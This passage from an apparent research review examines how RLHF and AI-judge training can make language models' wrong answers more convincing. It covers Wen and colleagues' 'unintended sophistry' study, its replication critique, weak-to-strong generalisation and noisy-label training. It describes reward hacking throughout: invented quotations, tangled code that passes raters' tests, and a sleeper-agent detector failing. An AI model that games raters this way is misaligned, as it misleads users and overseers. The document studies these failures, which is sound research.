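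To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Because $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, the data clearly support slow growth but only weakly support the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. The researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

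The practical advice is to let a policy drift only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In an experiment on weak raters, a shortage of ratings can therefore be mistaken for incompetent rating. If correctness peaks and then falls, the experimenter should repeat the run with several times as many ratings from the same raters. A later and higher peak would suggest that the reward model had too little data.

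Both studies show only how a policy exploits an imperfect copy of its raters. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out the raters' own mistakes.

### A policy that convinces its own judge

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this second kind of error with an AI judge in place of people. The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on grade-school mathematics questions. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to make the accepted ones more probable and the rejected ones less so. A program checked final answers against a key that neither the judge nor the training used.

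On 1,319 new questions, the judge's approval rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Correctness went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after, while $t-f$ fell from 31 points to 6. By the formula above, the Matthews correlation dropped from about 0.28 to about 0.1. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and correctness remained flat.

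A model that judges itself might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the new wrong answers. On a sample of 128 questions, that judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. They had tidy steps and faulty arithmetic, and were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before, so the policy hadn't just learned to write longer answers.

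Other judges also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones still passed. Using this three-judge panel as the training reward worsened the problem because the policy learned to satisfy all three. A larger judge not used in training was then fooled more often too.

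In a comparison run that rewarded answers matching the key, the judge's approval stayed level, which supports the conclusion that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But correctness rose by only 3 points in this run, so the method taught the policy very little even with perfect rewards. Flat correctness under the judge is therefore weak evidence of a stall. The rise in $f$ is stronger evidence, and it matches the prediction that wrong answers become more convincing. It doesn't show that correctness falls, as it has for some policies trained against weaker judges.

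The experiment also lacked a true competence gap. Zhou had made the policy answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The judge got 93% of the problems right when it had to solve them itself. It failed at judging because it looked at the proposed answer instead of working out its own. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when made to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge therefore resembled a competent rater in a hurry more than one who lacks the necessary knowledge.

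Chance also affected the results. Of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three showed the same inflation, with the false positive rate rising from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and two showed none. Whether a policy finds a weakness seems to depend partly on which answers it produces early on, so an experimenter who trains only one policy could easily reach the wrong conclusion in either direction.

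Zhou's results also show how the difference between approval and correctness can mislead. That difference equals

$$A - c = (1-c)\,f - c\,(1-t)$$

and it can't exceed $1-c$, the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the difference after training was less than 9 points. That sounds safe, yet the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. A small difference may only mean that the policy makes few mistakes.

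### Better policies and the same judge

Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that catches most of a weak model's errors but few of a strong model's. That judge was Qwen2.5-72B, one of 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. On matched questions, its $f$ rose from 32% for the weak model to 83% for the strong one. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every judge. Acceptance of correct answers rose only a little, since it was already high.

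Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, which give a judge an easy reason to reject the answer. The researchers confirmed that these errors became rarer as models improved, though they relied on another AI model to identify them. When strong models go wrong, for instance by overlooking a case early on, the rest of the argument follows consistently from the mistake.

This result shows a problem with experiments that compare different policies only after training, because a large policy's false positive rate may have been high from the start. The experimenter has to measure $f$ for each policy before and after training and attribute only the change to the ratings.

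Judges trained on older models' answers can be less accurate when judging newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges on answers from older, weaker models. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model and had to pick the correct one regardless of order. On olympiad-style mathematics, all three judges did worse with newer models' answers to the same questions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the judge and the training method. The largest drop was from 71.4% to 65.2%, for a judge with 24 billion parameters. When trained on the newer models' answers instead, it scored 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, the drops were at most 1.8 points.

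These losses are far smaller than the 51-point change in $f$ that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different measurements and different judges, and Singh and colleagues had trained theirs for the job. A judge that sees a correct answer beside a wrong one can also look for the mistake at the step where the two first differ, which a judge with a single answer can't do. Experimenters comparing results across studies should check whether raters judged answers singly or in pairs.

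A reward model in RLHF has the same problem, because it learns from one policy's outputs and then scores those of a better one. Gupta and Joshi argue that tests on fixed sets of outputs may understate how often automatic checkers accept a policy's errors during training. In October 2026 they wrote that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Chenyu Zhou's comparison with the untrained judge is close to such a measurement, but it used DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

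### The same policy and different judges

The third change, weaker raters, is the easiest to study, because experimenters can have several judges assess the same outputs. Zhou did this without any training. Qwen3-1.7B generated 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, a judge picked the one it judged best, and hidden tests checked the choice. With Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge, approval exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 for the best of 16, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as judge, the gap between approval and the pass rate for the best of 16 was 38 points.

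Size alone is a poor measure of a judge, however. Gemma-3-12B produced a difference of 52 points, larger than that of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many correct programs that its approval was 11 points below the true pass rate, but with more lenient instructions its approval of the same programs was 72 points above it. To get a series of steadily weaker raters, an experimenter therefore has to order them by their measured $t$ and $f$, with the instructions held constant.

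Weakening the judge may also make little difference on the hardest questions. *Variation in Verification* reports balanced accuracy, the average of $t$ and $1-f$, for which guessing scores 50%. On mathematics questions of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were steadily better at judging them. On hard questions, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as judges improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o was also hardly more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model for filtering the answers of strong models. Medium questions are therefore best for studying rater weakness, because the judge's ability makes more difference there.

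### Varying the policy while the rater stays fixed

None of these studies trains a whole range of policies against one fallible rater. Gao and colleagues came closest, with two policy sizes, but their rater was right by definition. Chenyu Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, but the judge grew along with the policy:

| Policy and judge | Correctness before | Correctness after | Judge's approval after | Wrong answers accepted before |
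|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 18% | 16% | 79% | 67% |
| 4 billion | 31% | 30% | 91% | 65% |
| 8 billion | 32% | 33% | 95% | 44% |
| 14 billion | 42% | 39% | 92% | 61% |

Approval ended far above correctness at every size, so a bigger judge did not close the gap. But no policy became more capable than its rater, so the table can't show what happens when one does.

A better test would take four or five models from one family and train each twice, once on the verdicts of a fixed rater and once on the correct answers. The rater should come from a different family, so that it is no more likely to share one model's blind spots than another's. The graph's horizontal axis should show correctness after ground-truth training, because parameter count is only a rough guide to ability.

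Such a sweep would separate the effect of ability from the effect of training. Suppose the rater accepts 30% of a small model's wrong answers before training and 45% after, but 60% and 62% of a large model's. The large model's errors are more convincing, but training on ratings contributed little to the difference. If the large model's figures were 60% and 90%, the effect of training on ratings would be growing as the competence gap widened.

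Comparing model sizes would also show whether training on ratings recovers a steady or shrinking share of the performance gap as models grow. If it recovers about 70% for small and large models alike, the result fits what an optimist about generalisation might predict. If the share drops to 10% for the large ones, the rater's limits have begun to matter. Two sizes could show that the share fell, but several are needed to see whether it falls gradually or collapses once the policy becomes more capable than the rater.

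The runs must involve comparable amounts of optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy moved less far from its starting model in the same number of training steps. Stopping every run after the same number of steps could therefore make large policies look safer than they are. The experimenter should save each policy at regular intervals and compare policies at equal distances from their starting models and at equal levels of training reward. The largest models will also make few mistakes on questions that suit the smallest, so the test set needs enough hard questions that models of every size get a usable number wrong.

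A second sweep could keep the policy fixed and use progressively weaker raters. Both sweeps widen the competence gap, the first by strengthening the policy and the second by weakening the rater. If a given gap has the same effect on $f$ and on the performance gap recovered in both sweeps, researchers would have some reason to treat a weak rater with today's model as a stand-in for an expert with a future model. If the effects differ, experiments with weakened raters could miss problems that appear only when the policy becomes more capable.

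## The experiment with time-limited human raters and its failed replication

Wen and colleagues tested the effects of RLHF on real people. They trained language models on rewards meant to resemble human verdicts, then used about 150 hours of raters' time to compare the models' work before and after training. The results, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, fitted the prediction that wrong answers become more convincing after training. But another team later found that in the reading part of the experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the stories. When both had access, training made the policy much more accurate.

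### Tasks and training rewards

Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by telling them to deceive, training them on bad examples or giving them rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". They called behaviour that arises this way "unintended sophistry".

Each question from QuALITY, the reading test, offered the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The policy started as Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments. For APPS, the programming test, they used DeepSeek-Coder, a model of about the same size. They trained it on about 2,100 reference solutions, and it then had to write its own Python programs.

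The researchers tried two rewards for reading and one for programming:

| Reward | Task | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | QuALITY | A model trained on 8,525 verdicts by people who judged answers and arguments without a time limit |
| General reward model | QuALITY | A model trained on 38,716 choices between chatbot responses by users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website |
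| Two easy tests | APPS | 1 point if the program passed the two simplest unit tests, otherwise 0 |

The programming reward used no human ratings, because there were too few to train a reward model. The researchers based it on simple tests instead, because raters in their pilot had relied on simple tests of their own. They counted a test as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it. The reward approximated time-limited raters fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts.

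### How people judged the outputs

The researchers hired 45 people to judge answers about stories and 20 to judge programs. Each person judged ten practice items, and the researchers then dismissed those who had been careless, had cheated or had blindly agreed with the model. The 35 remaining readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 remaining programmers were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. The screening probably made the test harder for the model, since it removed some of the people who were easiest to persuade.

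Readers had three minutes per question, with the full story on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none judged the same question twice. Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for a question about a story.

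The sample for each task contained 250 questions. On 200 of them, the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On each of the other 50, only one model was right, and the researchers reweighted the results to match the models' normal performance. They calculated false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, which avoids comparing easy mistakes with hard ones. If the balance was even, there were about 100 such questions, which would give each change in the false positive rate a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

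### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

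Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The table can therefore be used to estimate a figure that Wen and colleagues don't report, the change in the share of correct outputs that raters accepted. If correctness stays at $c$, the formula for approval implies

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2c}$$

where $E$ is the raters' error rate. Correctness on QuALITY was close to 50%, so $t$ rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by nearly 10 with the task-specific one. On APPS it hardly changed. Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs.

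Lang and colleagues made a related prediction about raters who can't see everything. If training leaves correctness unchanged, these raters should accept more wrong answers, reject fewer correct ones, or both. They noted that the experiment showed only the first effect, and expected the second to appear in a study with more models and tasks.

A few gullible raters do not explain the increase in errors. When Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the model's work before and after its training, the average increase was statistically significant for both reading rewards (p = 0.003) and just significant for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten raters. Raters did not try less hard on the trained model's work either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds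 compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

As a control, the researchers also trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, the training didn't reward better explanations, and people were often left unsure. On APPS, raters became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked. The comparison suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the increase in convincing errors.

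### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

The starting model also invented evidence, but often badly. Raters complained that some of its quotations were nonsense or supported the other answer. It sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence looked more relevant. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supplied a quotation with named economists and a figure of $1.7 billion a year in gains for the UK economy. The rater agreed because of the statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated.

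Some arguments used real passages from the story selectively, so checking that a quotation existed wasn't enough. Others drew conclusions that didn't follow. One argued that hybrid journals followed "green" open-access practices because they let authors pay for open access, and a rater found the logic reasonable.

Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's usually failed the first. Passing these tests didn't mean the programs were closer to correct. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. The starting model's program was clearly structured, so the rater could see that it left out a condition. The trained model's was so tangled that the rater gave up reading it and relied on three tests, all of which it passed.

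Training also removed errors that raters knew to look for. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program referred to the two previous customers without checking that they existed, a familiar mistake that raters caught at once. The trained model's program avoided this mistake but was still wrong, even though it passed five of the rater's tests.

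After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching on average, which supports the impression from these examples that they had become harder to read.

The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, the method did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss persuasive errors that arise from ordinary reward training. The RLHF model may also have had no internal sign of deception, since a model can write a misleading program without representing it as wrong.

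### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that they first reran the QuALITY training with the general reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, found that training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model was similarly skewed, answering "B" to 88.5% of questions. The original team hadn't known about this.

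The policy had so little reason to choose carefully because the code cut every story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories ran to thousands. Llama 2 could have taken in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation no longer contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story, which shows that it could understand the stories but doesn't directly test its judgement of what was missing.

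These figures imply a low ceiling. If a policy answered correctly whenever the extract was sufficient and guessed otherwise, its accuracy would be

$$11.4\% + \tfrac12 \times 88.6\% \approx 56\%$$

The starting model was already at about 52%. A policy might score slightly above 56% by using hints, but even training with a perfect reward could have improved it very little. The flat correctness on QuALITY is therefore not evidence that weak raters kept the model from improving. The control trained on true correctness did improve, but if it used the same extracts, its correctness was subject to the same low limit.

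The reward models had even less information. They were given the question, both options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. An appendix to the original study lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received an extract. A reader could easily have taken the omission as shorthand. The study never mentions that the stories were shortened.

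The people who judged the final outputs did have the full stories. Their verdicts measured how persuasive the policy had become but were not used to train it.

### What happened with full stories

Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the whole story. The policy had to read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and then justified its choice.

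Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the required format, because early in training the policy often ran out of space before answering. But guessing would have scored only 50%, so the policy must have learned to use the stories. Training with a reward model based on general human preferences therefore improved correctness, which supports the claim that RLHF is useful on tasks that raters can judge.

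The team then withheld information as in the original setup, giving the policy only short extracts and the reward model no story, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so the team concluded that reward hacking had disappeared.

That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires the training reward to rise and accuracy to fall. The training reward still rose in this run. If it rose because the arguments sounded better while the answers remained guesses, people might well have accepted more of the wrong answers. No people judged the answers, so we can't tell whether the run reproduced the effect that Wen and colleagues found.

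It also doesn't support one of the critique's stronger statements, that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. Accuracy stopped falling while the text was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have made the difference. The missing text clearly explains why accuracy was near 50% rather than above 70%.

The new instructions may also have mattered because invented quotations were one of the main tricks in the original experiment. The instructions told the policy that a checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. This gave the policy less to gain from inventing quotations, whether or not anyone could read the whole story.

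Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did no human study. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget didn't cover the further runs needed to separate the effects of the new model from those of the new instructions. They argue that the task-specific reward model must have the same problem because it was also trained without the stories, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

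### The original team's reply

The original team's reply to the critique appears in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's forum post but not in the conference version, which has the same title. Wen's team wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the aim was to study what a policy learns from flawed supervision. They hadn't told the policy to mislead people, trained it on misleading examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argued that a hackable reward doesn't by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional, since all reward models of human preferences can be hacked.

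That fairly answers the charge that the team had effectively designed the deception, but it doesn't make the experiment a test of ordinary RLHF. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would let the model read them. In the reply, the team calls the work a "model organism", which means a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions. That is a more modest aim than the paper's stated one of testing standard practice.

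The team replied to the objection about the shortened stories that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still face this problem. Even if that is true, the cuts make the result much less informative about weak raters. If the policy can't find the answer in the shortened story, the experiment can't show whether training on approval would have led it to replace a correct answer with a more persuasive wrong one.

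The defence of the reward models is stronger. The team left the story out to imitate real raters with little time, who can't check a long text for every answer. The team's own human results give this some support. When half of the outputs are correct, $t-f$ equals one minus twice the error rate. Before training, readers with three minutes and the full story therefore accepted correct answers only about 14 to 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which is not far from how they would have done with no information.

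But even a hurried rater can search the story for a name or check whether a quotation exists, so a policy that invents evidence runs some risk of being caught. There is no such risk with a reward model that isn't given the story. The reward models were also trained on ratings collected under different conditions. The raters for the task-specific model had no time limit, and the Chatbot Arena users were comparing answers to unrelated prompts.

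The first author also pointed out that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, including verified quotations.

### Who could read the story

The disagreement is easier to assess if we distinguish the information available to the policy from the information available to the reward model, which replaces the rater during training.

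| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model doesn't see the story |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees the whole story | Corrected run: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Neither team ran this |
| Policy sees a short extract | Neither team ran this | Original run: accuracy stayed near 50% and people accepted more wrong answers. Rerun with the newer model: accuracy stayed near 50%, with no human raters |

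In the original run, the policy had no way to get the answer and the reward model had no way to check it. The corrected run made it possible for the policy to find the answer and gave the reward model the text to check it against. Neither run tested the competence gap at issue in the wider dispute, in which the policy has knowledge that its rater lacks.

That case belongs in the top right corner. A policy given the whole story could answer correctly, but a reward model without the story would have to score the argument alone. Correctness might still rise if true answers are easier to defend, because the story contains more real evidence for them. If invented evidence is rewarded just as highly, training does not favor true answers, and the policy's errors could become more convincing while it stops using the information it has.

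Chandna and colleagues think Llama 2 would very likely have exploited the reward less if it had been able to read the whole story, because it could have gained so much by answering truthfully. But truthful answers earned a high reward in their corrected run, where the reward model had the story too, so we can't tell from this what an informed policy would do with an uninformed rater.

Lang and colleagues raise the same question in general terms, asking whether raters with limited information cause problems only for weak models that can't honestly improve or also for more capable ones. The original QuALITY experiment doesn't show which is true, because its model couldn't honestly improve. In the closest published experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), a model that had read the story learned to persuade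 a judge that hadn't, without making the judge more accurate. But the researchers assigned the side the model argued for, so its own answers couldn't become more or less correct.

In the QuALITY experiment, a policy trained to score well with a reward model that couldn't check its claims learned arguments that also persuaded human readers who could check them. This wasn't guaranteed, since many tricks that raise a reward model's score look absurd to a person. The result still shows that persuasive errors can transfer from an automatic reward to human raters, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such errors in a policy that knows the right answer.

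### What survives for programming

The programming result is more reliable. The reward came from a program that ran two tests, so missing text was not a problem there. Raters had the full problem and could run the code, and the policy usually had the information it needed too.

The training code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, so the policy saw only part of about 30% to 35% of them. The code also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. In their forum post, they add that a policy with half a problem description might write complicated programs to cover conditions it couldn't see. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun the programming experiment.

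The control trained on true correctness is another reason to doubt that explanation. It probably had the same length limits, and so the same pressure to write dense code, but its programs misled people far less and raters' confidence became more accurate. The limits could still have made the effect larger when combined with the weaker reward.

The more important doubt is that the false positive rate could have risen without any program becoming more deceptive than the ones raters already missed. Training on two easy tests removes wrong programs that fail easy tests, and those are the ones that raters catch. Suppose half of a policy's wrong programs fail an easy test before training and a fifth do afterwards. If raters reject all the programs that fail and accept 60% of the other wrong programs, both before and after training, the false positive rate rises from 30% to 48%. These numbers are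 invented, but they nearly match the measured rise from 29.6% to 47.9%.

If training had only filtered out the obvious errors, a user who relies on a few simple tests would still accept more faulty code, but the model would not have learned new ways to fool people. The tangled code suggests that training did more than filter, although the evidence for how much this contributed comes mostly from selected examples.

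The raters were also competent programmers whose main handicap was the time limit. With ten raters and one 7-billion-parameter policy, the experiment can't show how the effect changes with the ability of either, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of variation among raters as a limitation. Their programming result is good evidence that optimising for hurried raters' checks can make faulty work harder for them to catch, even when the policy has room to improve. It is much weaker evidence about raters who wouldn't recognise the fault however long they looked.

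## Learning from faulty labels and from easier tasks

Optimists about generalisation expect a capable model to learn what its raters meant without copying their mistakes. Researchers have tested this by training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. They have also trained a model on correct feedback for tasks that raters can judge, then tested it on harder tasks.

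### The weak-to-strong procedure

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the faulty-label design in 2023. A small language model takes the place of human raters, and a larger one takes the place of a future AI that knows more than they do. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label a new set of questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
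2. Train the large model on those labels, without showing it the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it can do with perfect labels.

The performance gap recovered then shows how far the large model got beyond its supervisor. In an experiment with photographs, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied labels that were 56.6% accurate. A classifier built on a newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on these labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered

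$$\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 42\%$$

This version of the measure starts from the supervisor's accuracy rather than the large model's accuracy before training, and the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a supervisor scores 50%, the large model scores 60% before training and 56% after training on the supervisor's labels, and correct labels would have brought it to 80%. The large model recovered 20% of the gap measured from the supervisor's accuracy, but −20% measured from its own starting accuracy, because the labels made it worse. On chess puzzles, some large models trained by very weak supervisors also did worse than the same models without that training.

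### Good results on language, poor results on preferences

OpenAI's team tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
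|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models were closer in ability | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the responses, without the preference labels |

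The confidence method changes the target that the large model learns to match. Let $w$ be the probability that the supervisor gives to "correct", and let $s$ be 1 if the large model itself leans towards "correct" and 0 if it doesn't. The new target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,s$$

The largest models used $\alpha=0.75$. If the supervisor gives an answer no chance of being correct ($w=0$) but the large model's prediction leans towards correct ($s=1$), the target is 0.75, so training favours the large model's prediction. When the gap in size between the two models was widest, this method raised the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, it relied on knowing roughly how many answers should be correct, and related methods failed when one answer was much more common than the other.

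The task closest to RLHF was predicting human preferences. The small models learned from half of a set of human comparisons used for ChatGPT, then labelled the other half for the large models. Extra training on the responses raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining this with stopping at the best moment brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the true labels, which developers wouldn't have for work beyond their raters' competence.

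This poor result may be weaker evidence about correctness than it seems, because the "true" label was whichever response a person had chosen. A large model may have already learned to tell true scientific statements from false ones and need only a hint that the supervisor wants the true ones. It is less likely to have learned the preferences of ChatGPT's raters, so it may have had little prior knowledge to offset wrong labels. The team did not explain why the results differed between the tasks. They also stopped before the reinforcement learning step, so the experiment measured how well a reward model predicts preferences but not how the reward model's remaining errors would affect a policy trained on it.

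The gap between models trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones persists in later work. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes this gap and tries to close it by learning which weak labels to trust.

### Which mistakes a model copies

A model that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover none of the gap. Large models in the OpenAI experiments partly did this. When the supervisor was much weaker than the model, accuracy often rose and then fell, even before the model had seen every label once. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy was highest would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

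The large models also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a model agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of the model's answers must repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

Models copied more of their supervisors' mistakes when they could predict them more easily. In one test on science questions, the supervisors used only part of the information available to the large model, so it could reproduce their errors exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers flipped the same number of labels at random, the model became much more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each question as an opinion, such as "I think this is correct". Ordinary training then recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the added opinion. The confidence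 method recovered about 5%, down from about 80%.

That extreme case may be the closest to training with human raters. Language models learn from human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, so a common misconception might be almost as easy to copy as an opinion printed in the question. In the experiments, larger models also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the team warned that the mistakes of small language models may be unusually hard to imitate, which would make the results too optimistic.

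The models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions, another advantage that future models may lack. The photograph experiment is useful here because the newer vision model had been trained without labels, and the classifier still recovered 42% of the gap.

Later theoretical work supports the view that the kind of mistake matters. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the trained model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for a model outdoing its supervisor: greater capacity, stronger restraints on how it fits the labels, or stopping training before it absorbs the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training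 for too long. The restraints and early stopping both depend on limiting how closely the model fits the labels, and a long run of reinforcement learning could weaken both.

### Why reinforcement learning pushes harder

Labels written in advance stay the same as the model learns. Suppose a supervisor wrongly approves every answer that contains an invented quotation, and 1% of the answers in the training set contain one. Then 1% of the examples teach this mistake throughout training. In RLHF, the policy writes the answers. If answers with invented quotations earn more approval than average, the policy writes more of them, and a mistake that affected 1% of ratings may eventually affect most ratings. On the language questions in the weak-to-strong experiments, the large model only marked existing answers as right or wrong, so it could not make such mistakes more frequent in this way.

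Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used an intermediate design in which they trained models by reinforcement learning on an answer key that contained mistakes. For a chosen share of questions, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, then rewarded the model for matching the key. The models were from the Qwen and Llama families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

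When 30% of the answer key was wrong, most models did almost as well as they did with a perfect key. At 50%, Llama models did worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen models did worse on graph puzzles. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the key was wrong. One possible reason is that sound reasoning earns a reward on every question the key has right, while no single bad habit produces all the wrong answers in the key.

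Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to what the models had learned earlier. On mathematics, Llama fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones, and even when its answers were right, its reasoning often didn't support them. They then gave a small Llama model more mathematical text and a set of worked solutions before reinforcement learning. After this preparation, it improved even with an answer key that was 70% wrong. Whether a model improves despite its supervisor's errors therefore depends partly on the model, so an experiment with one model family could easily mislead.

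In another test, the researchers removed the answer key and rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Only models specialised in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model got better at science at first, but collapsed after about 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding models for being certain instead led to collapse in every setting.

Success with a faulty answer key is a poor guide to what happens with faulty raters. The policy can't change the wrong answers in a key, but raters may accept a wrong answer because of the explanation the policy writes. The policy can also influence labels taken from the majority of its own answers.

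### Training on what raters can judge

Developers could avoid many faulty labels by asking raters to judge only easy tasks. This helps with harder tasks only if the model's improvement carries over to them.

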